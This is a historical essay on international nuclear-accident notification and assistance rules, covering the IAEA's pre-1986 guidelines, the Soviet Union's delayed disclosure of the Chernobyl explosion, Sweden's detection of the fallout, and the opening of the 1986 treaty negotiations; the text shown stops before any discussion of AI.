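# Chernobyl, the 1986 nuclear accident conventions, and the question of a similar agreement for AI

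## Nuclear accident cooperation before Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Ukraine, then part of the Soviet Union. Wind carried radioactive material over much of Europe, and the outside world did not learn of the accident for two days. Five months later, on 26 September, governments from both Cold War blocs adopted two treaties. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (the Notification Convention) obliges a state to warn others when radioactive material from an accident crosses or may cross a border. The Assistance Convention, in full the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, sets the terms for requesting and giving help.

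Five months is very fast for a treaty among dozens of states, which raises the question of whether a serious accident involving artificial intelligence (AI) would lead governments to similar agreements as quickly. But officials had been trying to write such rules since the 1960s, and although every attempt at a worldwide treaty had failed, they had much of the wording by January 1985.

### How an accident in one country reaches another

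When uranium atoms split inside a reactor, they leave radioactive fragments that keep producing heat after the chain reaction ends. Operators therefore have to keep cooling the fuel after they shut the reactor down. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor of the US Congress, surveyed reactor safety abroad seven months before Chernobyl. Its report, *International Response To Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985), lists three barriers between the fuel and the outside air in the most common kind of nuclear plant, which is cooled by ordinary water: a metal sheath around the fuel, a sealed cooling circuit, and a containment building of steel and concrete. A release large enough to harm the public must get through all three, which requires both a molten core and a failed containment building. Steam or burning hydrogen can burst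 the building, or molten fuel can sink through its floor. Chernobyl's reactors were a different Soviet type, the RBMK, so the list of barriers does not fully apply to them.

Once radioactive material escapes, the weather determines who is affected. People near the plant breathe in radioactive particles or receive radiation from outside the body, mostly soon after the release. Later, the particles settle on crops, pasture and reservoirs further away. An accident at a plant near a border can affect a neighbouring country that has no reactors and therefore, as GAO noted, very little equipment or expertise for dealing with it.

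Three years before Chernobyl, Collins and Emmerson, two safety officials at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), listed measures to protect people in *The Agency's role in emergency planning and preparedness for nuclear accidents*: sheltering indoors, evacuation, traffic control, diversion of contaminated farm products and water, and potassium iodide tablets. Most of these work only if they come early. The tablets fill the thyroid gland with ordinary iodine so that it takes up little of the radioactive kind, but people need them before the radioactive cloud arrives or very soon after. Cows that graze on contaminated grass pass radioactive iodine into the milk that children drink, so a ban on milk is useful only in the days when the iodine is still there. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* reports that milk and green vegetables carried unacceptable levels of contamination after Chernobyl,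 and that by 1996 doctors had found about 800 cases of thyroid cancer among people exposed as children.

A foreign government can order these measures in time only if someone tells it about the accident, and the plant's control room staff are the first to know. Collins and Emmerson give the operator "unequivocal responsibility" for the first assessment, because only the operator can see which safety systems have worked. The news then has to pass from the plant to the national authorities, and from them to governments abroad.

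IAEA planners divided an accident into an early phase of hours to a day or two, an intermediate phase of days to weeks, and a late phase of months to years. They estimated that substantial resources from other countries would take two or three days to arrive, so a country would have to handle the early phase alone. Because warnings could arrive sooner than help, warning and assistance were different problems, and the drafters eventually covered them in separate documents.

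### The IAEA and national control of reactor safety

The IAEA was the obvious place to write rules, since it had members on both sides of the Cold War. It originated in a proposal that President Eisenhower made in December 1953. Fischer recalls in *Looking back* that its main purpose was to be arms control, by reducing American and Soviet stocks of bomb material until neither side could launch a surprise knock-out blow. When the agency opened in 1957, there was no prospect of that. By 1985 it had 112 member states, including the Soviet Union and its allies. Its nuclear safety programme employed 30 professionals on a budget of a little over $5 million a year.

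The agency had once had stronger powers on paper. Its founding statute allowed it to require safety measures in projects that it assisted, and in 1960 its Board of Governors, the smaller group of member states that supervises it, authorised up to two safety inspections a year of each such project. According to Fischer, the agency never formally appointed a safety inspector. In 1976 the Board replaced the inspections with advisory missions, which went only where the host state agreed. When the agency began a series of safety codes for power reactors in 1974, the Board decided that they would be recommendations, and a second debate in the 1980s ended the same way. Resistance came from the Soviet side and also from some Western European experts, who suspected, wrongly in Fischer's view, that the codes were meant to impose American standards on the French and German nuclear industries.

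This reflected a general view that a reactor's safety was the business of the country that owned it. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, explains the view by comparing power plants, which stay in one place, with ships and aircraft, which move between countries and had long been subject to binding international safety rules. This difference is a fair reason to leave the design and licensing of plants to national regulators, but it doesn't justify having no rules on warnings, since radioactive material from an accident can cross borders.

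### The Nordic agreement and the abandoned draft of the 1960s

The first international agreement on help after a nuclear accident was the *Nordic Mutual Emergency Assistance Agreement in connection with radiation accidents*. Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the IAEA signed it in Vienna on 17 October 1963, and it came into force the following June. The United Nations Treaty Series printed it in 1965. Its terms anticipate most of what later agreements contained. The country that asks for help directs the foreign personnel while they are on its soil. It repays the helpers' costs within sixty days of receiving the claim, and it takes on lawsuits arising from their work, except against individuals who caused damage deliberately or through gross negligence. Each party names the office that receives requests.

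The agreement did not require a country to tell the other parties that an accident had happened. Its provisions depended on a request for help, which a government might make late or never. The IAEA's Director General could send an observer, but only after the affected state had notified him and in consultation with that state. Under the secrecy clause, a country that sent help could not make a public statement about the accident without the recipient's consent. The lack of a duty to notify was perhaps no great loss for four friendly neighbours, but a worldwide agreement on the same model would have lacked the provision that mattered most in April 1986.

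An assistance agreement open to many countries was drafted at the IAEA in the mid-1960s. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, citing a Board meeting of 24 February 1967, governments eventually judged it unattainable. Before 1979 the IAEA played only a minor part in emergency planning.

### Three Mile Island and the second attempt

On 28 March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, overheated and partly melted. The containment building held, no significant radiation escaped and nobody was physically injured. But it was the first major accident at a civilian power station, and it made the IAEA's emergency work suddenly important. American officials found out afterwards that similar incidents had occurred in Switzerland in 1974 and in Ohio in 1977, and that the operators at Three Mile Island had not known of them. Technical support staff on the site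 grew from 10 to almost 2,000 within two weeks, and specialists from Italy, Japan, Spain, Switzerland and Taiwan helped with the recovery. Few countries could have found that many people. When the IAEA sent out a questionnaire, 44 of the 56 countries that replied thought they might need outside help after a serious accident.

Sigvard Eklund, the Swedish Director General of the IAEA, recommended two international conventions, one on prompt notification and one on mutual assistance. Governments concluded treaties on both subjects in 1986. The Board rejected his proposal, saying that clear guidelines would suffice. It was willing to expand the safety programme, at first with voluntary funding, while France, West Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom repeated that national authorities bore the ultimate responsibility for safety. Governments did accept advice on request. Yugoslavia, for example,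 asked the agency to review the emergency plan of its Krško plant in 1981, and the next year invited it to observe a two-day exercise involving some 70,000 people.

The United States made its own attempt in 1981, limited to assistance. State Department lawyers wanted to settle several questions before an accident happened. These included whether victims could sue a foreign engineer whose advice to the operator made matters worse, who would command the foreign team, who would pay and for what, and whether a local court could seize the team's equipment or a tax office could charge duty on it. The department also noted that nobody had settled whether a country had any duty to notify others of an accident.

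Some European governments doubted that a convention was necessary. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States jointly submitted a text to the Board that asked for a group of government representatives "to prepare an international convention". On 24 February 1982 the Board adopted a milder resolution, which asked for a group of experts to study "the most appropriate means" of meeting the need for mutual assistance. GAO calls the outcome a compromise.

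The group met from 28 June to 2 July 1982, with 54 experts from 31 countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States. They accepted the substance of the American proposals but recommended putting it in an information circular rather than a treaty. An information circular is a non-binding document that the IAEA sends to its members.

The experts' stated reason was that negotiating a convention and getting states to accept it could take years. Advisory norms could come first, and negotiators might use them for a binding instrument "at a later stage", as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA put it. (They place that stage "some seventeen years" after Three Mile Island, but it came seven years after.) Time was probably not the only reason. GAO also mentions governments' unease about open-ended liability, and in 1985 the State Department told GAO that many states saw a convention as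 an intrusion into domestic matters such as the regulation of nuclear safety, a view the department did not share. The terms under discussion covered who would command and pay for a rescue team, not how states regulated reactors. But the three governments had asked for a convention on "nuclear safety co-operation" as well as on emergency assistance, and the mention of nuclear safety may have been enough to put governments off.

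### The guidelines of 1984 and 1985

The IAEA published the first circular, INFCIRC/310, in January 1984 as *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident*. Its recommendations cover the State Department's list almost point by point. The requesting state should have overall control on its territory, while the assisting party names a person who keeps operational control of its own team. The requesting state should reimburse the helpers' reasonable costs unless the two agree otherwise, admit equipment free of duty, and defend the helpers against lawsuits. Every state should give the IAEA the names of its competent authorities and contact points, meaning the national offices that send, receive and act on accident messages. Disputes that negotiation cannot settle should go to arbitration. States that use the guidelines are not obliged to request,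 offer or accept help. A technical annex advises states to ask for outside help as soon as they see they will need it, and to say at once what they know about the accident and what they lack.

A second group of experts met in May 1984 to consider how states should warn each other of accidents, and a second circular, INFCIRC/321, came out in January 1985 as IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). Its main contribution is a notification threshold, a test for whether a state has to report an event to others. An event is reportable if it has caused, or could cause, a release of radioactive material that crosses an international boundary "and which could be of radiological safety significance". The experts added a narrower rule for practical use. If a plant's emergency plan calls for alerting authorities outside the site, and its planning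 zone extends into a neighbouring country, that country's authorities should be told "forthwith". The message should identify the plant and give the time and nature of the accident, the characteristics of the release, the weather, the protective measures taken and the monitoring results. Contact points should be reachable at all hours, and states should test the lines frequently and agree on a language beforehand.

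In hindsight, two features of this text look weak. The practical rule depended on planning zones, which cover only the area around a plant, so it would never have applied to a reactor deep inside a large country, however far its cloud travelled. The general definition would have covered such an accident, but it left the government that had the accident to judge "significance". The experts also thought that a notification should not normally lead a neighbour to protect its people earlier, or more strictly, than the state where the accident happened. A neighbour that followed this advice would have had to wait if that state was slow to protect its own citizens.

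Both circulars were templates with wording that states could copy into bilateral or regional agreements. States could also adopt the assistance wording on the spot in an emergency. The wording had no legal force until two governments adopted it. The Soviet Union, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary had sent experts to the meeting of May 1984, alongside the United States and Britain, so Soviet officials knew the recommendations on notification well when the accident happened. In September 1986, IAEA Director General Hans Blix was asked what difference the new treaty would have made in April. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), he replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". By then the guidelines had served as the basis for the treaty.

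The blocs' agreement about emergencies did not extend to ordinary mishaps. In 1983 the IAEA began a trial of a system for countries to report unusual events at their plants so that others could learn from them. The Soviet Union agreed to join, but the United States held back because its officials expected to hand over the results of costly analysis and get little in return. Their suspicion had some basis, since the Soviet Union did not report a serious accident of its own at a meeting for sharing such information until September 1983, when it described a 1982 fire at a plant in Armenia that had knocked out the controls, including the safety controls.

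By 1985 even the United States, the main sponsor of a convention, had stopped asking for one. In comments to GAO on 6 May 1985, less than a year before the Chernobyl reactor exploded, the State Department argued that American agencies could make any help conditional on the recipient's acceptance of the guidelines, and that a treaty would bring no better terms. The department also wrote that other governments were not ready to negotiate a treaty: "we see no prospect of an imminent change in this situation".

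## The accident and what the Soviet Union disclosed

When Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, the IAEA had issued advice on warning other countries, but the Soviet government had no legal duty to follow it. The government announced the accident almost 68 hours later. Many of the papers its leaders read and wrote in that time have since been made public, several through the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records. They show in fair detail who knew what and when.

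### The explosion

Boris Shcherbina, the deputy prime minister who led the government's investigation, gave the most detailed early account that summer to the Politburo, the committee that ran the Communist Party and therefore the country. The minutes survive as the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986).

The plant's managers used a planned shutdown for repairs to run a test. If a plant loses outside electricity, the pumps that cool the reactor depend on diesel generators, which take time to start. The managers wanted to know whether the turbine, still spinning after its steam had stopped, could power the pumps until the generators started. They had not cleared the test with the reactor's designers or the state regulator. The test was delayed from 25 April into the following night, and a new shift took over at midnight without a proper briefing.

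The programme called for 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat. About an hour before the test, a fault in the power regulators almost stopped the reactor, and the operators brought it back to only 200 megawatts. By then they had withdrawn most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons (the particles that keep the chain reaction going) and so limit the power. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but the operators had six to eight. At 1:23:04 Moscow time the valves that feed steam to the turbine closed. This should have shut the reactor down automatically, but the staff had disabled that protection, apparently because they wanted to measure the turbine's vibrations afterwards. Someone gave the shutdown command 36 seconds later, and the reactor exploded about six seconds after that.

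The design of the RBMK explains why the explosion followed the command that should have prevented it. Neutrons split atoms efficiently only if something slows them down. In the most common type of reactor, ordinary water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. An RBMK slows the neutrons with graphite blocks and uses water mainly for cooling. Because the water also absorbs some neutrons, more steam leads to more power, which leads to more steam. Engineers call this effect a positive void coefficient, after the steam bubbles, or voids, in the water. Its strength varies with the state of the core. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, a new RBMK core does not have it, but at Chernobyl the used fuel, the position of the rods and the power level made it strong enough to overwhelm all other influences. Shcherbina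 told the Politburo that the effect had proved twice as large in working RBMKs as the designers had projected.

The control rods were also flawed. A section of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod, and when a rod was fully withdrawn, there was water in the channel beneath the graphite. Water also absorbs neutrons, and as the rod came down, the graphite pushed it out of the bottom of the core a few seconds before the absorbing part of the rod arrived. This had little effect when only a few rods were withdrawn, but when nearly all of them were, an emergency shutdown briefly raised the power in a reactor already prone to runaway increases in power.

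The operators could not easily see the danger because their instruments updated the information on the rods only every five to seven minutes, although operators sometimes had to react within seconds. No automatic system shut the reactor down at very low power. The reactor also had no containment building, so the explosion threw part of the fuel into the open air.

### What Moscow knew over the weekend

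The first news to reach the leadership was wrong. According to the diary of Vitaly Vorotnikov, a Politburo member, summarised in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), the plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, informed Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary responsible for energy, who told colleagues that the fire was out and the reactor undamaged. The same day, Makukhin, the first deputy minister of power, sent the party's Central Committee a written report, *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS* (1986). He wrote that firefighters had put the fire out at 3:30 and that staff were cooling the core, which was in fact too badly damaged to be cooled. He added that the Health Ministry saw no need to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat, where most of the plant's workers lived.

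The KGB, the Soviet security service, had better information about the town. In *About the Explosion at Chernobyl NPP*, Bykhov (1986) reported from Kyiv to Moscow on 26 April that radiation in Pripyat was 4 to 14 microroentgens a second, or roughly 14 to 50 thousandths of a roentgen an hour. That is at least several hundred times the natural level. The roentgen measures exposure to radiation, and a few hundred within a short time can kill. The levels Bykhov reported would not have made anyone in Pripyat ill that day, but they contradicted the impression that the accident was over.

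Shcherbina's commission flew to the site on Saturday and found that the situation was worse than reported. The reactor was still open when the evacuation of Pripyat began at 2 p.m. on Sunday, more than 36 hours after the explosion. According to Shcherbina, 1,100 buses completed the evacuation in under three hours. Vladimir Gubarev, whose secret letter to the Central Committee is among the papers in *Top Secret Chernobyl*, wrote that the radiation situation in the town "was clear within an hour", but that the local authorities could do nothing without orders from Moscow.

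On Monday 28 April the Politburo discussed the accident. The minutes, in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986), are close to verbatim. Dolgikh reported one person dead, one missing and 130 with radiation sickness, and a reading of 1,000 roentgens near the reactor. He said the cloud had spread 60 kilometres. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, replied that at high altitude it had reached Vilnius, in Soviet Lithuania, the day before. Vilnius is nearly 500 kilometres from Chernobyl, in the direction of Sweden.

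Mikhail Gorbachev, the party leader, said they should issue a statement quickly, and several members agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, until recently the ambassador in Washington, remarked that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway, which suggests he did not yet know that anyone abroad had detected them. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, wanted wording that would not cause panic, and proposed sending special information to "our friends", meaning the allied countries that had bought Soviet reactors. Gorbachev answered that the Soviet public should be told first. According to the minutes, nobody proposed warning the countries in the path of the cloud.

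### How Sweden found the accident

The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) reports that some of the institute's 25 permanent measuring stations, which dated from the years of atmospheric nuclear weapons tests, registered the first radioactive cloud on Sunday, 27 April. The institute began to collect the data systematically only on Monday, after the alarm had come from elsewhere.

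At about 7 a.m. on Monday, Swedish time, a radiation monitor at the Forsmark nuclear power plant north of Stockholm went off for one employee after another. They had picked up contamination on their shoes outdoors, but the plant's managers assumed that one of their own reactors was leaking. According to a chronology kept by Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, they closed the gates, sent about 700 people to a decontamination station in a nearby village (other accounts say 600 or 800) and prepared to shut reactors down. Operators of two oil-fired power stations got ready to replace the electricity, and the power company planned to cut its sales to Norway. The Studsvik research centre, 200 kilometres down the coast, also recorded raised radiation levels, and its managers suspected one of their own laboratories for a while.

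Sweden's defence research institute ran a network of air filters designed to detect nuclear tests. At 12:15 its staff heard about the presumed leak at Forsmark and analysed the newest filter from Stockholm. The proportions of the different radioactive substances showed that they came from a reactor. Every morning the institute also received a calculation of where the air over its stations had come from, and that day the path led back over Lithuania or Latvia, Belarus and Ukraine. At about 1 p.m. the defence institute told the radiation institute that no Swedish plant could be the source and listed five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

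Five people at the Swedish nuclear inspectorate reached a similar conclusion from other evidence. One of them, Frigyes Reisch, recalled in Nuclear Engineering International that contamination was weaker at the plants further west, so the wind must have brought it from the east. The filters held no cobalt, which ruled out a ship's reactor, because the stainless steel casing around its fuel would have left some. The Swedes immediately informed the IAEA and their scientific attaché in Moscow.

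Anyone with the right instruments and a weather map could therefore narrow the source of a large release to a few sites in about six hours, without help from the country responsible. But they could not learn from the filters what had happened inside the plant, how much more material would escape or for how long.

Schmemann's dispatch to the New York Times, *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*, reports that a diplomat from the Swedish embassy telephoned the Soviet committees for atomic energy and reactor safety and the Ministry of Electric Power, and that all three said they had no explanation. The officials who answered may not have known about the accident, but senior officials at the power ministry did, since Makukhin had signed his report two days earlier and the minister had gone to Chernobyl.

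At 9 p.m. Moscow time, a newsreader on Soviet television read out a four-sentence statement. It said that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, that the authorities were dealing with the consequences and helping those affected, and that a government commission was at work. It did not give the date of the accident, mention radiation or offer any advice. The state news agency, Tass, followed it with a dispatch about reactor accidents in the United States. Still, this was the first nuclear accident the Soviet Union had ever announced. *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident* (Christensen, 1986) quotes a Western diplomat who called saying anything at all "a big step forward".

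### From the first statement to Gorbachev's address

Soviet announcements grew longer over the next two weeks but still disclosed far less than the leaders knew. Vorotnikov's *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* (1986) record that Dolgikh told the Politburo that day that the situation was "catastrophic" and the reactor practically destroyed. Members of Shcherbina's commission had received such high doses that others would soon have to replace them. The same day, the government called the accident a disaster, said that two people had died and announced the evacuation. The Los Angeles Times' *Thousands Flee Soviet Disaster* reported that, according to officials in Sweden and West Germany, the Soviets had asked them how to put out a reactor fire.

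On 30 April the Soviet foreign ministry closed Kyiv, 130 kilometres south of the plant, to diplomats and foreign journalists. The next Soviet statement reported 197 injuries and said that the release was decreasing, but the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit 197 Injuries, Claim Crisis Is Controlled* noted that the statement gave no figures for how much radioactive material had escaped. On 1 May the authorities in Kyiv held the usual May Day parade through the city centre, with schoolchildren among the marchers. In a statement that day, kept by the Reagan Library (1986), the United States complained of the Soviet "close hold on information" and said that some foreign missions were advising their citizens to leave the Kyiv area.

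Shcherbina and other officials first met the press on 6 May. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Cite Local Officials' Misjudgment* (1986) reports that they took ten questions, allowed no follow-ups and called the announcement of 28 April "timely". They said that 204 people were in hospital, but the secret minutes of the Politburo group that managed the accident, since published in *Top Secret Chernobyl*, record 3,454 at 9 a.m. that day, 367 of them with radiation sickness. Shcherbina gave the highest current reading at the reactor site as 0.010 to 0.015 roentgens an hour. Boris Yeltsin, then a junior member of the leadership, had just told journalists in West Germany that levels close to the reactor were as high as 200 roentgens an hour. The two men may have meant different spots, but people abroad could not have judged the danger from Shcherbina's figure.

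Two days later the Health Ministry raised the permitted radiation exposure of the population tenfold, and in special cases fiftyfold. A Russian newspaper studied the secret minutes and concluded that the change was meant to reduce the number of people who would need examination and treatment, according to a summary in the Los Angeles Times (1992). Alla Yaroshinskaya, the journalist and parliamentarian who copied the minutes in 1991, also links the new limits to the mass discharge of patients. The dates fit her account only loosely, because the number of people in hospital kept rising after the change and stood at 10,198 on 12 May, so the discharges came at least several days later.

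Blix, the IAEA's Director General, was the first senior outsider to get real access. He went to the Soviet Union in the second week of May and saw the plant from a helicopter. He later told the IAEA's member states that the Soviet government had said in Moscow on 9 May that it was willing to give the agency information about the accident. On 14 May, eighteen days after the explosion, Gorbachev spoke publicly about Chernobyl for the first time. In a television address, he accused Western governments and media of exploiting the accident and proposed an international early warning system. A week later the IAEA's Board decided to hold a meeting of experts on the accident.

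### Why the announcement took so long

The Soviet defence at the time was that people at the plant had misjudged the accident. The documents give this some support. Bryukhanov and Makukhin both misled Moscow, and Ryzhkov told the Politburo that Saturday's news had been "more or less calm". But this explains only Saturday's delay. By Sunday the commission had seen the reactor, and the government was evacuating a town of some 45,000 people. It announced the accident 31 hours after the first bus left. Even on Saturday, part of the problem lay outside the plant, since the KGB had sent its readings to Moscow. Yuri Israel, the head of the state weather service, said in July that Ukraine's government had received first information at 11:20 on Saturday morning and comprehensive data on Sunday.

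Habitual secrecy explains more, and it had also helped to cause the accident. Bryukhanov told the Politburo in July that he and his staff had not known that "something similar" had happened at the Leningrad plant in 1975. Over the weekend of the accident, officials withheld information inside the country as well as from foreigners. Chernobyl lies about 20 kilometres south of the border with Belarus, according to the OECD NEA's *Chernobyl*, but the Belarusian party leader, Nikolai Slyunkov, complained in July that his republic had not received the information that went to Ukraine. On 28 April the head of the KGB, Viktor Chebrikov, told his colleagues that the population was calm and that few people knew about the accident. Soviet officials treated accident news as something to release on instruction, and neighbouring countries were among the last to receive it, but the secrecy at home makes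 a special plot against foreigners seem unlikely.

Gromyko's remark is direct evidence that the leadership feared panic, but he was discussing how to phrase the statement, and nobody at the meeting argued for staying silent. There is more evidence from the following weeks that the leadership feared blame, in the Tass dispatch about American accidents and in the claim that local experts were at fault. At the July meeting each ministry blamed another. The power ministry had run the plant, and the nuclear industry's own ministry had designed the reactor. Gorbachev accused one of the industry's deputy ministers of trying to shift all the blame onto the station's operators.

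Disorder was probably as important as any of these. Asked in July why there had been no timely information, Shcherbina said that nobody had understood the situation at once and that the country had no system for urgent radiation warnings. According to *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (Chernyaev, 1986), Gorbachev said that "nothing was ready", neither civil defence nor the medical services. He also asked why the leadership had first heard about the cloud from the Swedes. Ryzhkov's remark about Vilnius in April suggests that the leadership had some news of its own, but no Soviet office was responsible for alerting Sweden to a radiation reading in Lithuania.

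It is less certain than popular accounts suggest that Swedish inquiries forced the announcement. The Politburo decided on 28 April to publish a statement, and the minutes do not mention Sweden or the hour of the meeting. It would probably have announced something soon anyway, but the Swedish inquiries may have led it to do so that evening, and because of them the world heard the news from Sweden first. Savranskaya (2020), in the second volume of *Top Secret Chernobyl*, cites a memorandum to the CIA director according to which the agency also learned of the accident first from Sweden and then from the Soviet statement.

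### What the delay cost other countries

Sweden's average radiation dose was small. The Swedish radiation institute very tentatively estimated the collective dose, the sum of the doses that everyone in the country will receive from the fallout over the years, at 10,000 person-sieverts. That is a little over one thousandth of a sievert for each of Sweden's 8.4 million people, about as much as a person gets from natural sources in several months to a year. Doses varied widely by place, because rain brought down far more of the cloud in some areas than others. Around the town of Gävle, outdoor radiation at first rose to about 100 times its usual level. Soviet officials told reporters on 6 May that levels in neighbouring countries were five times normal.

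The institute did not think that a warning would have called for drastic measures. It never considered iodine tablets necessary, though pharmacies sold more of them, and it did not tell people to stay indoors. It concentrated on milk, and 28 April was still early enough to act because the grazing season had just begun in the south. Farmers in areas where contamination exceeded the limit kept their cows in the barn. Iodine in milk from the dairies stayed well below the limit of 2,000 becquerels a litre (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), and even the high readings were around 200. A sample from one farm reached 2,900.

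Some of the damage would have happened even if Moscow had given advance notice, because a warning could not have kept the caesium off the ground. It lasts for decades and collects in lichen, which reindeer eat. In the worst areas, much of the reindeer meat contained more than 30 times the permitted amount of caesium.

Sweden lost mostly time and certainty. Its emergency plans assumed an accident at one of its own twelve reactors and gave a detailed role to only five of its 24 counties. On Monday morning, Forsmark followed those plans and sent its workers away, although nothing was wrong with the plant. The uncertainty lasted beyond the first day because the Chernobyl reactor kept releasing material and a second, weaker cloud reached southern Sweden around 9 May. Only the Soviet Union could have provided a useful forecast.

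Delay was more dangerous closer to the reactor. Soviet citizens suffered most, and their own government could have warned them directly. Sweden limited milk in the first days of its emergency. The children in Ukraine and Belarus who later developed thyroid cancer needed such limits immediately, because the air and pastures there carried far more radioactive iodine. A rule requiring governments to inform other states would have helped these children only indirectly, by making it harder to keep the news from them.

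### The Vienna meeting and its revision

The Soviet Union gave its second account of the accident at the IAEA's review meeting in Vienna, held from 25 to 29 August 1986. Rudolf Rometsch, a Swiss nuclear scientist, chaired the meeting, and the chemist Valery Legasov led the Soviet presentation. Governments that had received four sentences four months earlier now received a long technical report with a sequence of events. At Blix's request, the agency's advisory group on nuclear safety, INSAG, wrote up the results in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1. The group and the Soviet experts prepared it together as an agreed text.

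INSAG-1 recorded that the RBMK had a positive void coefficient and lacked full containment, but it placed the main responsibility on the operators, who had repeatedly broken rules. Nuclear professionals in the West had their own reasons to accept this account. According to a history in Nuclear Engineering International, they had to persuade worried publics that a similar accident could not happen at home, and it helped that they could point to an unusual reactor and a reckless crew.

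In July, the Politburo had heard an account more critical of the reactor than the one given in Vienna. Shcherbina's commission also considered the operators' mistakes the key cause, but it said that serious design flaws had turned those mistakes into the worst accident in the industry's history. These flaws included the effect of the control rods in the first moments of insertion. The commission's experts judged the RBMK incompatible with modern safety requirements and predicted that an international inspection would get the reactor "ostracized". Legasov himself told the meeting that the RBMK's weak spot had been known for 15 years. The remedies were mostly changes to the reactor, such as extra absorbers, more highly enriched fuel and a doubled minimum number of rods in the core. Shcherbina also recommended building no new RBMK plants.

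On 21 July, the New Zealand newspaper The Press reported the public verdict in *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident* (1986). In Vienna the following month, the Soviet delegation disclosed the void coefficient but did not give a full account of the control rods or of how long its engineers had known about the reactor's weaknesses. Foreign experts could not check at the time because the Soviet Union controlled the wreck, the recordings, the design files and access to the surviving witnesses.

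In 1992, after new Soviet studies had become available, the advisory group revised its findings in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident*, known as INSAG-7. In its published summary, the IAEA says that the group stands by the general conclusions of 1986. This is a little misleading, because INSAG-7 gave considerably less weight to the Soviet view that the operators were almost entirely to blame, and more to the physics of the core and the design of the rods. It concluded that the emergency shutdown may have been the decisive factor in the final power surge. It also found that some of the operators' supposed violations, such as running the reactor below 700 megawatts, had broken no rule. According to the July minutes, Shcherbina told the Politburo that a rule requiring shutdown at that level had "now" been established, which implies that the operators had not had one in April.

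INSAG-7 still faulted the operators for running the reactor with far too few control rods in the core. But the rules did not mention that a low rod count could make the emergency button dangerous. In July 1986, Bryukhanov admitted to the Politburo that he did not know why the limit of 15 rods existed, and said that everyone had been confident in the button. A Soviet court tried him and other members of the plant's staff in 1987, five years before the IAEA's advisers corrected their account of the accident.

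## How two treaties were concluded in five months

While the Soviet government was still releasing its casualty figures bit by bit, other governments began to discuss binding rules. On 2 May 1986, six days after the explosion, the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, spoke to reporters on his way to the G7 summit of industrial democracies in Tokyo. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), he said the key question was whether a country should have to provide detailed information about an accident at one of its nuclear plants. A treaty with that obligation opened for signature 21 weeks later.

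### From the Tokyo summit to the IAEA Board

The G7 governments did not all give the accident the same weight. The Los Angeles Times' *3 Nations Vow to Raise Nuclear Issue in Tokyo* (1986) reports that Japan, Italy and West Germany wanted nuclear safety to be a major topic, but the American secretary of state, George Shultz, did not want Chernobyl to dominate a meeting at which Washington hoped to discuss terrorism. In their joint statement of 5 May, the leaders offered help, called nuclear power an increasingly widely used source of energy and said each country was fully responsible for the safety of its own plants (Reagan Library, 1986). They also urged governments to draft a convention on reporting accidents, starting from the IAEA's guidelines.

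Japan chaired the summit and softened the text. The Japan Times (2017), citing diplomatic records that Tokyo declassified that year, reports that Japanese officials removed the words "radiation" and "concerns" from a draft. They wanted to keep an international consensus behind nuclear power while the cause of the accident and the scale of the damage were still largely unknown. Japan then had the IAEA's *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* sent to all the agency's members, including the Soviet Union.

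Australia, which was outside the G7, proposed two agreements in early May, one on notification and one on emergency assistance, as its expert recalls in the minutes attached to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). West Germany pressed for special sessions of the Board and of the General Conference, the assembly of all IAEA members.

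The idea of a treaty was already circulating when Gorbachev spoke on Soviet television on 14 May. According to an American cable in the Reagan Library (1986), he proposed an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy, including a system for reporting reactor accidents and a mechanism for assistance. He also called for a special conference in Vienna to discuss the regime, and for a stronger IAEA. The White House replied the same day in a statement also kept by the Reagan Library (1986). It complained of "unfounded charges" in the speech, but said that the proposals deserved the most serious consideration and that the United States strongly supported prompt reporting of accidents.

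Gorbachev followed up with letters. In a message to Blix, which the IAEA circulated, he asked for work on the regime to begin "without delay". At the end of May he wrote to Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, that governments could put the duties to warn and to assist into "a special international convention or conventions", and that the Soviet side was still considering the question (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, 1986). The Board had already decided on 21 May, 25 days after the explosion, to convene government experts to draft agreements on both subjects.

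### Four weeks in Vienna

The experts met at the IAEA's headquarters from 21 July to 15 August. They came from 62 member states, twice as many as at the 1982 meeting on assistance, and ten international organisations also sent representatives. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) all took part, as did both Koreas, and Iran and Iraq, which were at war with each other. L.H.J.B. van Gorkom, the Dutch ambassador to the international organisations in Vienna, chaired the meeting, with deputies from Egypt, Brazil and East Germany. Three working groups divided the articles among themselves.

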